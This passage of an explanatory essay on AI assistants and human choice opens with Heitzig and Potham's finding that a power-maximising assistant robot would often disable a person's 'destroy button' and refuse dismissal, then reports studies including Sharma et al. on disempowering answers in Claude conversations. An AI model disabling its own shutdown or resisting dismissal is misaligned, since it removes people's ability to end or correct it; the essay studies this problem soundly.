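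The AI might also refuse to let Hanna dismiss it. In another example, a person can do more with a robot's help and can pause or destroy it. The robot would usually let her pause it, unless she was too likely to do so or depended too heavily on its help. But in most cases it would disable the destroy button, because losing its help for good would reduce her power. So an AI could start as Hanna's delegate and, because it gives weight to how much she can do, remove her ability to end the arrangement. London and Heidari's subway test would count this as unjustified paternalism if she had thought it over and still wanted to dismiss the AI. Heitzig and Potham derive these results for simple imaginary situations and call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

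*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) is about how giving one person more power can take it from someone else. For example, if an assistant keeps all of Hanna's evenings free so that she can see any of her friends at short notice, her friends may have to keep their evenings free too. Heitzig and Potham respond by giving most weight to the least powerful people. If two people each have 1 bit of power and the inequality setting is 1, no gain to one can compensate for the other losing their bit.

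### AI assistants that people already use

AI can affect people's choices without controlling anything. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, describe AI tools as "bottlenecks for our functionings" because people increasingly learn, work and meet one another through them. A tutoring system selects which lessons a pupil sees, and a social media feed affects who a person's friends are and what she thinks friendship involves. They propose judging an AI tool by its effect on Nussbaum's central capabilities, with particular attention to the conversion factors that determine whether people can really use it.

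Suppose Hanna's adviser recommends three of the twenty evening classes in her town. She could still take any of the other seventeen, which are listed on the library noticeboard, but if she has stopped going to the library, she will probably choose from the three. Her capability set is the same on paper, but the idea of conversion factors raises the question of whether she could take a class she will never hear about.

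The United Nations Development Programme, whose Human Development Reports have drawn on Sen's ideas since 1990, made choice the theme of its 2025 report on AI, *A Matter of Choice*. The report argues that AI's effects on people's lives depend on how societies decide to develop and use it, which is mainly a point about collective choice. A country's parliament could make excellent decisions about AI and still give citizens AI guardians, while someone in a badly governed country might have an AI adviser that suits her perfectly.

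*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far of how an AI assistant affects people's own judgement. It analyses 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. In the paper, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Since a conversation rarely reveals someone's real values, the study mostly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. For instance, a user who asks the AI to decide whether her partner is a bad person creates a potential for distorted value judgement, even if she would have reached the AI's answer herself.

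Only about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but still above 1 in 10,000. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000.

| Topic of conversation | Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment |
| --- | --- |
| Relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Society and culture | about 5% |
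| Healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| Software development | under 1% |

The potential was greatest in areas where it matters most who makes the choice. In conversations that could distort a user's actions, the AI most often wrote a complete script, such as a message to a partner, which the user appeared to send unchanged. Some users wrote that they regretted it immediately or that "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their values in this way in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or roughly 270, and signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%.

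A chatbot like this is formally an adviser, since it can't send the message. But a woman who asks it what to say, copies the answer and returns for the next line has made it something like a delegate. So which of the four arrangements applies depends on how a person uses the system as well as on what it can do.

Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment positively more often than average. Positive ratings were less common than average when there were signs that a user had acted against her values, but still more common when she had come to believe something false, presumably because she didn't know it was false. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which people gave up money to keep control of a decision. The stakes may explain the difference, since someone choosing between two meaningless shapes risks little by choosing badly, while a person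 writing to an estranged brother may be glad to leave the wording to somebody else. Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. If so, Sunstein would say that a company that stopped the AI from answering such requests would be overriding the users' choice.

Ratings are also a poor guide for a company that wants to protect users' judgement. Developers often train an assistant with a preference model, which learns to predict the responses people will like. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers and used a standard preference model to select among Claude's responses. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so training on preferences alone probably wouldn't remove them.

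The study's definition of disempowerment is narrower than any of the three views on which choice matters apart from its results. It covers actions taken on a person's behalf, but it treats deferring to others as harmless unless it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that don't fit her values. By this definition, Hanna isn't disempowered if her predictor always does what she would have chosen and she knows the facts. The same is true if a guardian makes decisions that happen to fit her values. The ratings of disempowerment potential come closer to measuring a loss of control, because they rise when a user hands over important decisions, whether or not the decisions turn out well.

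The study's numbers support only limited conclusions because it covers a single company's assistant and used Claude models to classify the conversations. More than 95% of the models' ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so many ratings could still be wrong. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that the potential for disempowerment had become more common. They couldn't say whether this was because the models had changed, different people were giving ratings, or users had become more willing to discuss personal problems.

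The most serious limit for Hanna's case is that the researchers looked at each conversation separately. They could detect regret only if a user expressed it in the same conversation, so the true rates are probably higher. A woman who asks once for help with a difficult letter may produce nearly the same conversation as one who hasn't written a letter by herself for three years. To tell them apart, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and occasionally ask them to write a letter without help.
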